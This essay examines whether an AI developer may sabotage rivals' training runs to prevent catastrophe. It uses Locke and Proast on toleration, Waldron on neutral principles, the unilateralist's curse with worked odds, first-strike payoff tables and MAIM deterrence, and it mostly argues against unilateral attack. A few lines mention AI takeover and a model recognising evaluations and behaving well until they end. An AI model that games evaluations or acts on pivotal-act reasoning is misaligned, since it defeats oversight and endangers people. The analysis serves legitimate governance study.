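John Locke was working on the same problem in exile in Holland. In his 1689 letter on toleration, reprinted in *A Letter Concerning Toleration and Other Writings* (Locke, 2010), he imagines two rival Protestant churches in Constantinople, under Turkish rule, and asks which, if either, has the right to take away the other's property and liberty. Locke thinks it is empty to answer that the orthodox church does, because "every Church is Orthodox to it self" and no judge on earth can settle the matter between them.

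Jonas Proast, an Oxford clergyman, replied in 1690 with *The Argument of the Letter Concerning Toleration, Briefly Consider'd and Answer'd*. He agreed that force cannot produce belief directly, but thought moderate penalties could make careless or prejudiced people consider arguments they would otherwise ignore. He also denied that he was giving every ruler a licence to impose his own faith. The ruler's power, he argued, was to bring people "not to his own, but to the true Religion".

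Proast was blunter in 1704, when he wrote in *A Second Letter to the Author of the Three Letters for Toleration* that nobody can have a right to bring others to a false religion by force, "how much soever he may persuade himself that it is the true". He complained that Locke kept attacking a right to enforce whatever the ruler believed, which Proast had never defended.

Proast was right that "rulers may enforce the true religion" does not imply that rulers may enforce whichever religion they believe to be true. Similarly, a rule that surgeons may amputate gangrenous legs does not permit a surgeon to amputate a healthy leg that she has misdiagnosed. A's executive can likewise argue that her warrant would not cover B's mistaken attack on A.

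In his *Third Letter for Toleration* (1692), Locke argued that if the law of nature requires rulers to promote the true religion by force, it requires this of every ruler, and each can obey only by enforcing the religion he judges to be true. Since rulers disagree, most would enforce false religions. The rule would do the true religion more harm than good, so Locke concluded that it could not have come from God.

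Proast had insisted that the true religion is undoubtedly true, and Locke asked who was undoubtedly the judge of it. The king of Denmark was judge in Copenhagen and the emperor in Vienna, just as the king of England was in England. Locke claimed only that they were "by as much Right Judges", not that they all judged equally well. A ruler who knew the truth had no greater right to decide the question for other people than one who did not.

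Mack points out in *Locke on Toleration* that every ruler takes his own religion to be true, so every ruler told to enforce his religion only if it is true will consider himself authorized. The condition therefore does not limit who will use force in practice.

This is slightly too strong. A conscientious ruler who knows he will have acted wrongly if his beliefs are false may check them more carefully than one who thinks sincerity is enough. Bayle hoped his doctrine would encourage people to do this. The condition also gives critics a standard for judging the ruler afterwards. But it does not restrain a ruler who has checked and remains certain.

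Proast also argued that a mistaken ruler would do little harm. If a ruler with a false religion used only moderate penalties, his subjects would examine the question, discover that he was wrong, and suffer nothing worse than "some tolerable Inconveniences". A could likewise promise to delay B's training run by only a few weeks.

Locke answered with the history of England's penal laws. In the first year of Elizabeth I's reign, a person who missed church paid a shilling for each Sunday or holiday. By the twenty-third year of her reign, the fine was twenty pounds a month, with prison for those who did not pay. Six years later, offenders who kept refusing could lose all their goods and two thirds of their land. In the thirty-fifth year, Parliament added banishment, and death for anyone who refused to leave or came back. Proast conceded that all coercive power rests on the sword, since people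 who will not submit to small penalties must eventually face large ones. A would also have to increase its penalties if B repaired its machines and started again.

Neither writer would have given this power to a private company. Proast gave it mainly to rulers, and to a lesser degree to parents, masters and tutors. Locke thought private persons should use force only in self-defence against unjust violence. A's best argument from Locke would therefore be that it was defending itself, and everybody else, against B.

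### Principles in other people's hands

Twentieth-century lawyers and philosophers took up the same problem in secular terms. *Can Targeted Killing Work as a Neutral Principle?* (Waldron, 2011) traces the idea of a neutral principle to the constitutional scholar Herbert Wechsler. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees "equal protection" but does not mention schools, so a court that uses it to end school segregation needs an intermediate principle about what equal protection means. In lectures in 1959, Wechsler asked whether lawyers had tailored such principles to reach the result they wanted. In his sense, a principle is neutral if lawyers would still follow it in later cases where they disliked the outcome.

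Gerald Dworkin addressed A's reply more directly in "Non-Neutral Principles" (1974). As Waldron recounts it, Dworkin began with defenders of Martin Luther King's civil disobedience. Critics asked them how King differed from George Wallace, the segregationist governor of Alabama, who had also defied the law. One answer is that King broke unjust laws and Wallace broke just ones. Wallace would have disagreed. The defender replies that people may break a law only if it *is* unjust, not whenever they *believe* it is, and that Wallace was wrong about the laws he broke.

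Dworkin accepted this distinction as fair. He called a principle non-neutral when the people whose conduct it is supposed to regulate disagree about how it applies. "One may break unjust laws" and "one may disable dangerous AI" are both non-neutral in this sense, but that does not make them false. Dworkin wanted to know when we can judge a principle by its correct applications alone, and when we must also consider what fallible people will do with it. For example, a principle so complicated that most people misapply it might do more harm than good, even if its correct applications were excellent.

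Waldron thinks misapplication always matters when the principle is going to become law, because people who argue for a legal norm can't control how others use it once it passes. His main example is a norm permitting governments to kill named civilians who have committed terrorist atrocities or are likely to take part in future ones. The norm's supporters imagine its use against Osama bin Laden. Waldron asks them to imagine it being used by al-Qaeda, which also claimed to be answering aggression, or by the Germans who killed Polish politicians in 1939 and 1940 and accused them of fomenting terrorism.

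Waldron explicitly denies any "moral equivalence" between a government and its enemies. He considers their justifications false and says the enemies offer them in bad faith. He argues that a legal norm is also available to people who will abuse it. He treats our discomfort at that prospect as a reason to look again at the norm and the arguments for it, but not as decisive.

A's critics can ask what Laboratory C would do with A's warrant without implying that C's directors are as honest as A's or that its AI is as safe, though they are often misunderstood on this point. A critic could believe that A is better in both respects and still worry about C having the warrant.

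A might try to exclude C by reserving the warrant for developers in liberal democracies. But Waldron is just as worried about officials on his own side. He recalls the Phoenix Program, in which American and South Vietnamese forces killed hundreds or perhaps thousands of village officials with communist sympathies. Britain once called Jomo Kenyatta and Archbishop Makarios terrorists, and both went on to lead their countries. South Africa's apartheid government tried to kill Albie Sachs in 1988. He lost an arm and an eye, and later became a judge of the country's constitutional court.

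Waldron then considers the reply that people can abuse any principle. A murderer may claim that he acted in self-defence, and nobody concludes that the law should abolish that defence. Waldron agrees, but points out that we do not take the killer's word for it. The police investigate, prosecutors bring charges in doubtful cases, and a court decides. Governments that carry out targeted killings tend to resist such investigations, sometimes for good reasons such as protecting their sources. A norm permitting these killings would therefore be easy to abuse and have few of the safeguards that make self-defence tolerable.

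How far this counts against A depends on what happens after the break-in. If A operates under a functioning legal system, B can sue, the police can seize A's records, and a court can decide whether B's model was dangerous. A would be in much the same position as someone who pleads self-defence. But a plan to stop all other AI projects may leave A too powerful for any court to restrain, and no court has power over both A and Laboratory C. A can rely less on the comparison with self-defence as its plan comes closer to a pivotal act.

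### McMahan's two levels

The philosopher Jeff McMahan gives A its most serious support. The laws of war give soldiers on both sides the same rights, whichever side started the war unjustly. But according to Waldron, McMahan argues that a soldier fighting for an unjust cause has no moral permission to kill people who are justly defending themselves.

McMahan calls these underlying principles the "deep morality" of war. They depend on which side is actually in the right. The law may still have to treat both sides equally, since each will claim that its cause is just. McMahan has considered, without deciding, whether deep morality should be kept separate from practice so that people do not draw rash conclusions from it.

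This view is hard to reject completely. A murderer does not gain a right to shoot a police officer by persuading himself that the officer is the murderer. If permission depended on sincere belief alone, careless and deluded people would have more permissions than careful ones. Waldron has doubts about McMahan's position but does not rely on them here. He accepts that a principle of deep morality can be judged by its true applications alone. The demand for neutrality applies to principles we intend other people to use.

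A's executive could therefore say that she is deciding what to do about B, not proposing a law for the AI industry, and Waldron reports that McMahan thinks deep morality can at least guide an individual's conscience. This may be enough to claim that the attack was permissible, but not to claim authority, because B has to be able to tell when it has a duty to stand down. A principle about who must obey whom functions as a law even if no legislature has passed it.

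The executive also faces the old difficulty about conscience, because she cannot consult the deep facts directly. She has to rely on her beliefs about them, and so does the chief executive of B.

### When the reply begs the question

Suppose a historian finds in B's records, twenty years later, that B's model would have killed thousands of people. She can say that A was right about B. Her claim rests on the records, and B's sincere disagreement at the time does not refute it. "We were right" does not beg the question when it is a claim about the facts. A can even make this claim before the attack, if it offers its evidence and does not treat its own confidence as proof.

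Suppose that A's executive calls B's before the attack and tells her to stand down because B's model is dangerous. B's executive has read her own team's results and thinks the model is safe. They disagree about whether the model is dangerous, so the call gives her no reason to accept A's authority unless she already shares A's view. Kilcullen and Kukathas make the same point about religion. Persecutor and victim cannot settle their dispute by appealing to the truth, because they disagree about what is true.

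Whether the reply begs the question therefore depends on what the audience accepts. If B's own engineers had found the same flaw, A could appeal to it without assuming anything B denied. B might still ask why A should be the one to act.

The reply has a similar fault when A offers it as guidance for everyone. The rule "the safe developer should stop the others" doesn't settle which of A, B and C should act, because each will consider itself the safe developer.

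People apply every rule through their own beliefs, so if fallible judgment ruined a rule, there would be no usable rules. A condition is useful for settling a dispute when the parties can agree on whether it has been met without first settling the dispute. Under a rule that nobody may disable a data centre without a court order, A would still have to judge whether the order was genuine, but A and B can both read the order and telephone the court, even if they disagree completely about B's model. If the condition were only that A is right about the model, they would have to settle that disagreement first.

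### Where the religious analogy is weak

A and B can test some of the claims they disagree about, whereas Locke thought that no judge on earth could decide between the two churches in Constantinople, and Bayle thought that the disputed doctrines were beyond human reason. For example, developers can test in a controlled trial whether a model obeys an instruction to shut down or can break into a protected network. A and B could agree on a test in advance and watch the results together. If B's model then failed, B could no longer dismiss A's warning as an article of faith.

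Bayle discusses a dispute of this kind. Two people see a golden globe from a distance and argue about what it is worth. One thinks it is solid and the other thinks it is hollow. Each can produce a hundred arguments, and the one who is wrong may well argue better. From a distance, they are no closer to agreement than two disputing theologians, but anyone allowed to weigh the globe could settle the matter.

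A usually has to judge B's unreleased models from published results, rumours and what it knows about its own systems. Amodei has proposed giving outside evaluators employee-like access, which could let them examine the models more closely. A and B could then argue from findings that did not depend on trusting either company.

Some claims about AI risk cannot be tested this way. A trial of B's current model may reveal little about a much more capable successor, especially if the successor can recognize a trial and behave well until it ends. Nobody can safely test whether a system would take over the world by giving it the chance. The claim that no government will act in time is a political forecast. Equally informed experts may also interpret the same result differently. The argument for forcible shutdown relies heavily on such claims because it is mostly about systems that do not exist yet.

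The two cases also differ in who gets hurt. Locke wrote that a neighbour's religious error harmed only the neighbour, whereas an error by B could kill people who had never heard of B. The persecutors would have rejected this contrast, because they believed that heresy endangered other people's souls as well. But A, B and C would all recognize the deaths an unsafe AI might cause as harms, however likely they thought them. They therefore have a reason, which Locke's two churches lacked, to want someone to be able to stop a dangerous project.

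Better evidence would strengthen A's position, but it would also remove the excuse of an honest mistake. Bayle forgave honest mistakes about doctrines that reason could not settle, but not mistakes that people could have avoided by looking. If A attacked B without running an available test, and B's model turned out to be safe, A could not defend itself by saying it had sincerely believed it was right.

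## What happens when several developers act on the same warrant?

Company A's chief executive could be honest and careful and still be wrong about a rival. The risk of such a mistake grows when other developers hold the same warrant. Suppose five developers, including A, B and Laboratory C, all accept that a developer may stop any run it sincerely judges catastrophic. None has to persuade the others first, so an attack happens as soon as one of the five sees an emergency, even if the other four have studied the same run and found nothing alarming.

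### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one decides that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and cools the planet.

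Even if all twenty countries want what is best for the world and their estimates are right on average, the outcome depends on the most favourable estimate, which is probably too favourable. Similarly, the highest bidder in an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth, a problem known as the winner's curse.

In the mathematical version, each of *N* agents estimates the true value *V* of some initiative, makes a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If *V* is negative, the chance that at least one agent goes ahead is

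P = 1 − F(−V)^N

where F(−V) is the chance that a single agent's error is too small to make the initiative look worthwhile. If *V* is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, one agent on its own goes ahead wrongly about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that somebody does is about 50%.

Bostrom and his co-authors also give a historical case that resembles A's situation. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that uranium could produce an enormously powerful explosion, but he decided to tell nobody. Other scientists may have done the same. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project because he concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

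Suppose a start-up begins a large training run that is in fact harmless. Five AI developers study it independently, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly seeing an emergency. The chance that all five get it right is 0.95^5, or 77.4%, so the start-up suffers a mistaken attack 22.6% of the time. If at least three of the five had to agree before any of them acted, a mistaken attack would happen only about 0.1% of the time.

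These figures are for a single review. If the five developers repeat the review every month, and their errors are independent from month to month, the chance of at least one mistaken attack within a year is about 95% when any of them may act alone and 1.4% when three must agree.

### When acting alone does better

Requiring agreement also has a cost, which appears when the start-up's run really is dangerous. Suppose that each developer has a 70% chance of recognizing a real emergency:

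| Who must see an emergency | Mistaken attack on a harmless run | Action against a dangerous run |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 22.6% | 99.8% |
| At least three of the five | 0.1% | 83.7% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 16.8% |

The last row shows the curse in reverse, where everyone must agree and so the most reluctant developer decides the outcome. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse myth in which the god Baldr could leave the underworld only if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, so he stayed there.

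Which rule is better depends on how likely a real emergency is and how bad each mistake would be. Let *q* be the chance that the run is dangerous, *W* the harm from attacking a harmless run, and *M* the harm from failing to stop a dangerous one. The expected harm under each rule is:

Any one may act: 0.226 × (1 − q) × W + 0.002 × q × M

Three must agree: 0.001 × (1 − q) × W + 0.163 × q × M

Letting any one developer act does less harm when

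M / W > 1.4 × (1 − q) / q

If half of all suspicious runs are dangerous, a missed emergency has to be only 1.4 times as bad as a mistaken attack. It has to be about 13 times as bad if one in ten runs is dangerous, and about 139 times as bad if one in a hundred is.

This result helps A, because it shows that the curse by itself does not refute the case for unilateral enforcement. Human extinction is far more than 139 times as bad as a wrecked data centre, so anyone who thinks extinction is the alternative can accept all of these numbers and still prefer to let developers act alone.

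A's executive still has to count everything a mistaken attack might cause. If an attack on a harmless run had a 1% chance of starting a war as bad as the catastrophe she fears, *M* could be at most 100 times *W*. If one run in a hundred is dangerous, requiring three to agree would then be the better rule. An attack on Laboratory C could plausibly carry that much risk, because C belongs to a state with an army.

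The calculation also assumes that the developers err independently. If all five always relied on the same test and read it the same way, the chance of a mistaken attack would be 5% and the chance of catching a real emergency would be 70% under any of the rules, so requiring a vote would not improve their accuracy.

Suppose that the developers reach a common verdict half the time and judge independently otherwise. The majority rule then allows mistaken attacks 2.6% of the time, more than twenty times as often as when they always judge independently. But letting any one developer act also catches fewer real emergencies, and the break-even condition does not change. It does change if the developers share only one kind of error. If they share false alarms, perhaps because they all use the same faulty test, the 1.4 in the formula falls to 0.7, which favours acting alone. If they tend to miss the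 same emergencies, the 1.4 rises to 2.8, because an additional developer is then less likely to catch what the others missed.

Developers can reduce the curse without holding a vote. A sensible bidder at an auction bids less than her estimate, because she knows that if she wins, everyone else thought the item was worth less. In an example by Bostrom and colleagues, an agent acting alone should act on any estimate above zero, but each of four agents should act only if its estimate is at least 1, which is one standard deviation higher. A's executive should likewise ask why none of the other developers has attacked the start-up. Their inaction is evidence that the run is harmless, unless they lack information that A has.

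*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong essay, argues that people already have plenty of reasons to conform and that acting alone has usually done more good than harm. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Stanislav Petrov. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their advice might have done harm in the past, when people were too deferential, though they suspect we remember the successes better than the failures.

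None of these examples is much like A's plan. Tubman and Schindler rescued people from those who held them captive or meant to kill them, which is closer to breaking a window to save a child. Petrov, a Soviet officer, did the opposite of launching a pre-emptive attack when he judged in 1983 that a warning of incoming American missiles was false and did not report it as real.

Society also has ways of catching individual errors, so the unilateralist's curse often does little damage. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. She can safely pass it on because later stages of testing are meant to catch such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse is mainly a concern for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI falls into all three categories.

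A could reply that the same argument applies to its rivals. One developer can also build a dangerous model alone, so the least worried developer decides whether the world has to face one. That is a good reason for someone to have the power to stop dangerous runs. But if every developer has that power, a run can be stopped whenever the most worried of them thinks it should be.

### The incentive to strike first

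The five developers in the example disagree only about a start-up that cannot retaliate. But if they hold A's warrant, they can also use it against each other. Suppose A and B each have to choose between waiting and disabling the other's machines. Each pair of numbers in the table below shows how good the result is for A, then for B.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
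| **A strikes** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both do best if both wait. If A expects B to wait, it should wait too, because 3 is better than 2. But if A expects B to strike, it should also strike, since 1 is better than 0. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one in which both wait and one in which both strike. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a similar pair of outcomes for a standoff between people and an AGI.

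A's choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to strike. If that chance is *s*, waiting is worth 3(1 − s) to A on average and striking is worth 2 − s, so waiting is better when *s* is below one half.

That threshold lets A trust the others in most cases, but it falls if being struck first is a disaster. If the 0 in the table becomes −10, A should strike whenever it thinks the chance of an attack is above about 8%. If each of the other four developers has the 5% chance of wrongly seeing an emergency at A, the chance that at least one of them does is 18.5%. That is above the threshold, so if A could disable all four, it would have a reason to do so even though none of them wished it harm.

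The problem gets worse if A believes the argument for forcible shutdown. On that view, waiting ends in extinction, so a successful strike is better than peace. If each side's payoff for a successful strike rises from 2 to 4, both should strike whatever they expect the other to do, and peace is no longer stable.

False beliefs are enough to cause all this. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers by security experts, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not it is true. Another contributor, James Fearon, doubts that AGI could reliably destroy a well-prepared country's nuclear weapons in a single strike. Even if he is right, a government that fears such a strike may attack to prevent it.

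Fear of retaliation has helped to keep nuclear powers from striking first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts this in a formula for how large the prize must be before a first strike is worth the risk:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage if it fails, and I is the upfront cost. If D is 100, I is 1 and the strike has a one in ten chance of working, the prize would have to be worth 910 to justify the strike. The paper's model of the AGI race leaves out this deterrent because it assumes that the winner would dominate the loser too completely for the loser to hit back. That assumption may be too strong for companies. B could sue A even if it could not hack A, and a state could respond to an attack on C by ordinary military means.

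Critch argues that a company can do much of this harm just by intending to attack, even if it never does. Employees change jobs, so rivals will probably hear of the plan. They will know that the company is willing to invade their property, and may fear for their own safety if an operation goes wrong. They will also see that whoever finishes first will control what happens next, including whose theory of AI safety gets tried. Both worries give them reason to hurry and take more risks.

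Critch thinks the company would also become harder to run. It would have to hire people who could tolerate an "us against the world" attitude, and new staff who questioned the plan might look like potential traitors. Once the company had a powerful system, its staff would feel pressure to use it before competitors could shut them down or prepare a defence.

These are predictions, and Critch gives no example of a company that went through this. But they fit the payoff table well, since news of A's plan would raise B's estimate of the chance that A will strike. They also suggest that keeping the plan secret would not solve A's problem, since a leak would then be even more alarming.

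### A threat that every state holds

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that mutual threats could keep the peace, through a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If a state sees a rival trying to gain sole control of superintelligence, they expect it to sabotage the rival's project, starting with covert cyberattacks and moving on to physical attacks if necessary. Since every major power can do this, none should expect such an attempt to succeed.

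MAIM easily meets the consistency standard, because its supporters assume that the United States, China and Russia can all make the same threat. But it would not help Company A much. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that pursuing total dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, and that sabotage in response is self-defence. A company planning to shut down every other AI project would be an obvious target for such sabotage.

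One objection is that the sabotage might not work. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably hit only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. In the war games the essay describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this only slowed the projects down. A delay may not deter a government that thinks it is competing for control of the world.

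Governments may also misjudge when to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and order sabotage, but the chips are for a national cloud-computing service. Officials could also miss a real breakthrough, since better algorithms are harder to spot than new buildings. Inspections would help, but MIRI considers the reasoning circular because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, yet they need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

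In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Peace then depended on neither side being able to win by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. He and two colleagues at the think tank RAND warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr would prefer that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects and protect their own so well that an attack would achieve little. In the payoff table, protection makes being struck first less disastrous, so A can be more suspicious before it has a reason to strike.

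*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that deterrence works only if the key people already believe in it, and some of them may not know about it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, so warnings, gradual escalation and inspections are better than "unstructured preemption". They also deny that deterrence needs a precise trigger, since countries avoid attacking the American power grid even though they don't know exactly what would provoke a nuclear response.

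This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to manage a bad situation, but it doesn't justify creating one. If A starts attacking its rivals without agreed warnings or inspections, it brings about the unstructured preemption that MAIM's supporters want to avoid.

### Do others copy a precedent?

The argument so far assumes that other developers would also act on A's warrant. Critics of powerful states often make a similar prediction, and we can check it against some history.

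In September 2002 the United States announced in its National Security Strategy that it might attack first to prevent a serious threat, even if it did not know when or where the enemy would strike. Henry Kissinger and Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, both in effect applied the reciprocity test to this reasoning. Kissinger, although he supported action against Iraq, had warned a month earlier that it was in nobody's interest to let every nation pre-empt whatever it defined as a threat. Annan told the General Assembly in 2003 that the reasoning could spread the unilateral and lawless use of force.

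Other governments soon borrowed the language. In December 2002 the Australian prime minister, John Howard, said he would be willing to strike terrorists in a neighbouring country before they attacked. In April 2003 India's foreign minister, Yashwant Sinha, said India had a better case for pre-emptive action against Pakistan than the United States had against Iraq. After the Beslan school massacre in 2004, the chief of Russia's general staff claimed a right to hit terrorist bases anywhere in the world.

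Examples of countries acting on these claims are harder to find. Australia did not bomb its neighbours, and India did not attack Pakistan at the time. When India did bomb a site in Pakistan in 2019, it called the strike pre-emptive, but a suicide bombing in Kashmir twelve days earlier had given it a much more immediate reason.

Kosovo is a stronger case for the critics. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without UN Security Council approval, and in 2008 the United States and many of its allies recognized Kosovo's declaration of independence. US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice said that Kosovo could not serve as a precedent for any other situation, which is a little like Company A wording its warrant so that nobody else qualifies.

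Russia treated Kosovo as a precedent anyway. When Vladimir Putin announced the annexation of Crimea in March 2014, he said Western countries had created the precedent themselves in Kosovo. He cited the case again in April 2022, when the UN secretary-general challenged him about Ukraine, even though Russia has never recognized Kosovo.

The two cases were very different. Kosovo's Albanians had suffered mass killings and expulsions, the UN ran the territory for almost nine years before Kosovo declared independence, and no NATO country annexed it. Russia took Crimea within weeks of sending in troops and had no comparable atrocities to point to. But a precedent can be useful even when it fits poorly, as Waldron's worry about norms in enemy hands suggests.

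Russia would probably have acted anyway and found some other justification, because it had a naval base in Crimea, had just lost a friendly government in Kyiv, and opposed NATO's expansion. Soviet troops had invaded Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and Russian troops had intervened in Moldova in 1992, all before NATO's bombing campaign over Kosovo.

The precedent may still have made the annexation easier for Russia by weakening Western protests. In March 2014, 100 countries voted for a UN resolution supporting Ukraine's territorial integrity, 11 voted against and 58 abstained. Some of the 58 may have thought the West was being hypocritical, but many also had economic or political reasons not to offend Russia, and nobody can say how they would have voted without the Kosovo precedent.

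The historical evidence suggests that other actors will readily copy A's justification, but it is much less clear that they will copy the attack if they have no other reason to make it. Critics of A should therefore rely less on imitation than on the incentive to strike first. A's attack would give B and C their own reason to attack, because they would know that A was willing to attack AI developers and that they might be next.

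### "Norms bind only good actors"

One reader replied to Critch that people who want to seize power will do so whatever others think, so a norm against pivotal acts restrains only people who care about the world. The reader argued that if a good team happens to build the first AI capable of a pivotal act, it would be better for that team to use it. The reader added that good teams would not need to race each other, because each would be just as happy for another to get there first.

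The reader had a point about people like Putin. If Laboratory C's directors plan to attack as soon as they can, Laboratory A will not stop them by promising to behave. A would do better to protect its machines and ask its government for help.

But the reply assumes that good teams can recognize each other. A's staff may think that C's directors are bad, and C's directors may think the same of A. The reader accepted that a good team should race against a bad one, so both would race.

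The unilateralist's curse can arise even when teams have no systematic bias in weighing the risks of acting against those of waiting. In the example, all five developers are well-meaning and each correctly identifies a harmless run 95% of the time, but at least one of them still launches a mistaken attack on such a run more than a fifth of the time. Because these developers are well-meaning, even a norm that binds only good actors could prevent those attacks.

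A norm can also affect people who do not respect it. C's directors may care nothing for rules and still want to avoid a fight that would wreck their own laboratory. If they are confident that the norm will keep A from striking first, they have less reason to strike.

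## Can the test expose a self-serving claim of necessity?

In the earlier calculations, the five developers made honest mistakes that were not biased in any direction. Real AI companies have money, jobs and reputations at stake, so their mistakes may be biased in their own favour. This is a particular worry when Company A says its attack was necessary, because A itself decided there was no alternative.

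A's claim of necessity has four parts:

1. A catastrophe is coming.
2. Nobody else will stop it.
3. A can stop it.
4. Others can trust A with the power it would gain.

### Which parts survive the swap

The first part sounds just as plausible when a rival says it. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agree that AI development needs to slow down. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, as quoted in Fortune (2026). That figure is no less credible if Company B's scientists repeat it, though an outsider may think it is far too high in either case.

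Hubinger added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. A company in that position can't assume that the catastrophe it warns about will come from another company's AI.

The swap can expose an error in the second part, the claim that nobody else will stop dangerous projects. If A and B both sincerely make this claim and both are ready to act, both are wrong, because each has overlooked the other. A can repair its claim by saying that nobody *trustworthy* will act, but then the second part depends on the fourth.

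Outsiders can, in principle, check the third part more easily, but it does little to distinguish A from the other laboratories. Laboratory C has the support of a state's spies and soldiers, so it may be better able than A to stop the others.

The fourth part usually fails. Neither A's executives nor C's directors would believe the other side's promise to use such power well. The first three parts are mostly about the world, but the fourth is about the speaker, who is asking for trust from the people with the most to lose if it is misplaced. Using the power well also requires both good judgment about which projects are dangerous and restraint once the rivals are gone. A might identify every dangerous model correctly and still use its position afterwards to fix prices or dictate policy.

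Without the fourth part, A has shown at most that somebody should stop the catastrophe and that A is one of several developers who could. That may be true and important, but it doesn't give B a reason to stand down for A in particular.

### Companies founded on distrust

The founders of several AI companies have relied on a milder version of the fourth part. They claimed that it would be better if they built the technology than if somebody else did, but they did not claim a right to stop anyone by force.

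OpenAI began with worries about Google, which owned the AI lab DeepMind. In a 2015 email to Elon Musk, Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes this email and a later one in which Musk says it would be very bad news if DeepMind won with its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Altman suggested that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it wasn't obvious what that required, a five-person board would decide, and his proposed members included himself and Musk.

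The founders soon had to ask whether they could trust each other. In 2017 they agreed that OpenAI needed a commercial arm to pay for computing power. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk demanded majority ownership, absolute control and the job of chief executive, and the others refused because control by one person would go against OpenAI's mission. OpenAI published this account while Musk was suing it, and chose which emails to include, so the account is not neutral.

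The refusal is still a good example of the reciprocity test. Two of the founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, reminded Musk that he feared an AGI dictatorship under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. They shared that fear, and concluded that OpenAI should not adopt a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. They could reach this conclusion without deciding whether Musk was a better man than Hassabis. They also told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgments during the negotiations.

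IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese news report, recounts that Amodei and the other founders of Anthropic left OpenAI because they thought it paid too little attention to safety. Amodei's own explanation of why he builds something he fears is more positive. He writes that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. A careful company could therefore make AI safer than it would be without that company, which is the purpose of his Race to the Top. To encourage this race, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice.

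This argument doesn't require Anthropic to be the only good company, and it can succeed only if rivals are willing to improve. But Amodei also needs a reason for Anthropic to be at the front of the field, since he admits that its being there speeds everyone up. His reason is partly that leaders can do more to make others improve. It is also partly distrust, since he has written that not building the technology either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers.

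Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and started xAI in March 2023. In a television interview that April, he said OpenAI existed because Google co-founder Larry Page had not taken AI safety seriously enough. He now distrusted OpenAI too and accused it of training its AI to lie. He proposed to build a "maximum truth-seeking" system, which he thought would be less likely to destroy humanity because it would find people interesting.

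OpenAI's founders set out to provide an alternative to Google. Within eight years, people who had left OpenAI, including Musk, one of its founders, had started two companies as alternatives to it. Anyone who distrusted Altman could give the same reason he had for starting a company. Some of these companies might have appeared anyway, since there was a great deal of money to be made, and some of the distrust may have been justified. But anyone who justifies acting on the grounds that they are better than their rivals should expect others to use the same argument against them.

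### What an outsider can infer

If three companies each claim to be the most trustworthy developer, at most one of them is right. An outsider's probabilities for the three claims therefore can't add up to more than 100%, so their average is at most one in three.

One of the three may be much more trustworthy than the others, and there may be good evidence of this, so an outsider need not give them equal odds. The other two may be wrong about themselves without lying. Even the most trustworthy of the three might not be trustworthy enough to act alone.

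It does follow that the claim by itself is weak evidence. Bayes' rule gives the effect of any piece of evidence *E* on the odds that A is the most trustworthy:

new odds = old odds × P(*E* if A is the most trustworthy) / P(*E* if A is not)

Suppose an outsider thinks A has a one in three chance of deserving the title. A would be 95% likely to claim the title if it deserved it and 90% likely if it didn't. Hearing the claim raises the outsider's estimate only from 33.3% to 34.5%, because A would probably have made it either way.

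An outsider can learn more from what a company gives up than from what it says about itself. As an invented example, suppose A makes an expensive sacrifice for safety, which the most trustworthy developer would make 60% of the time and a less trustworthy one 20% of the time. The sacrifice triples the odds that A is the most trustworthy developer, raising the probability from one in three to 60%.

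### Experiments on self-serving judgment

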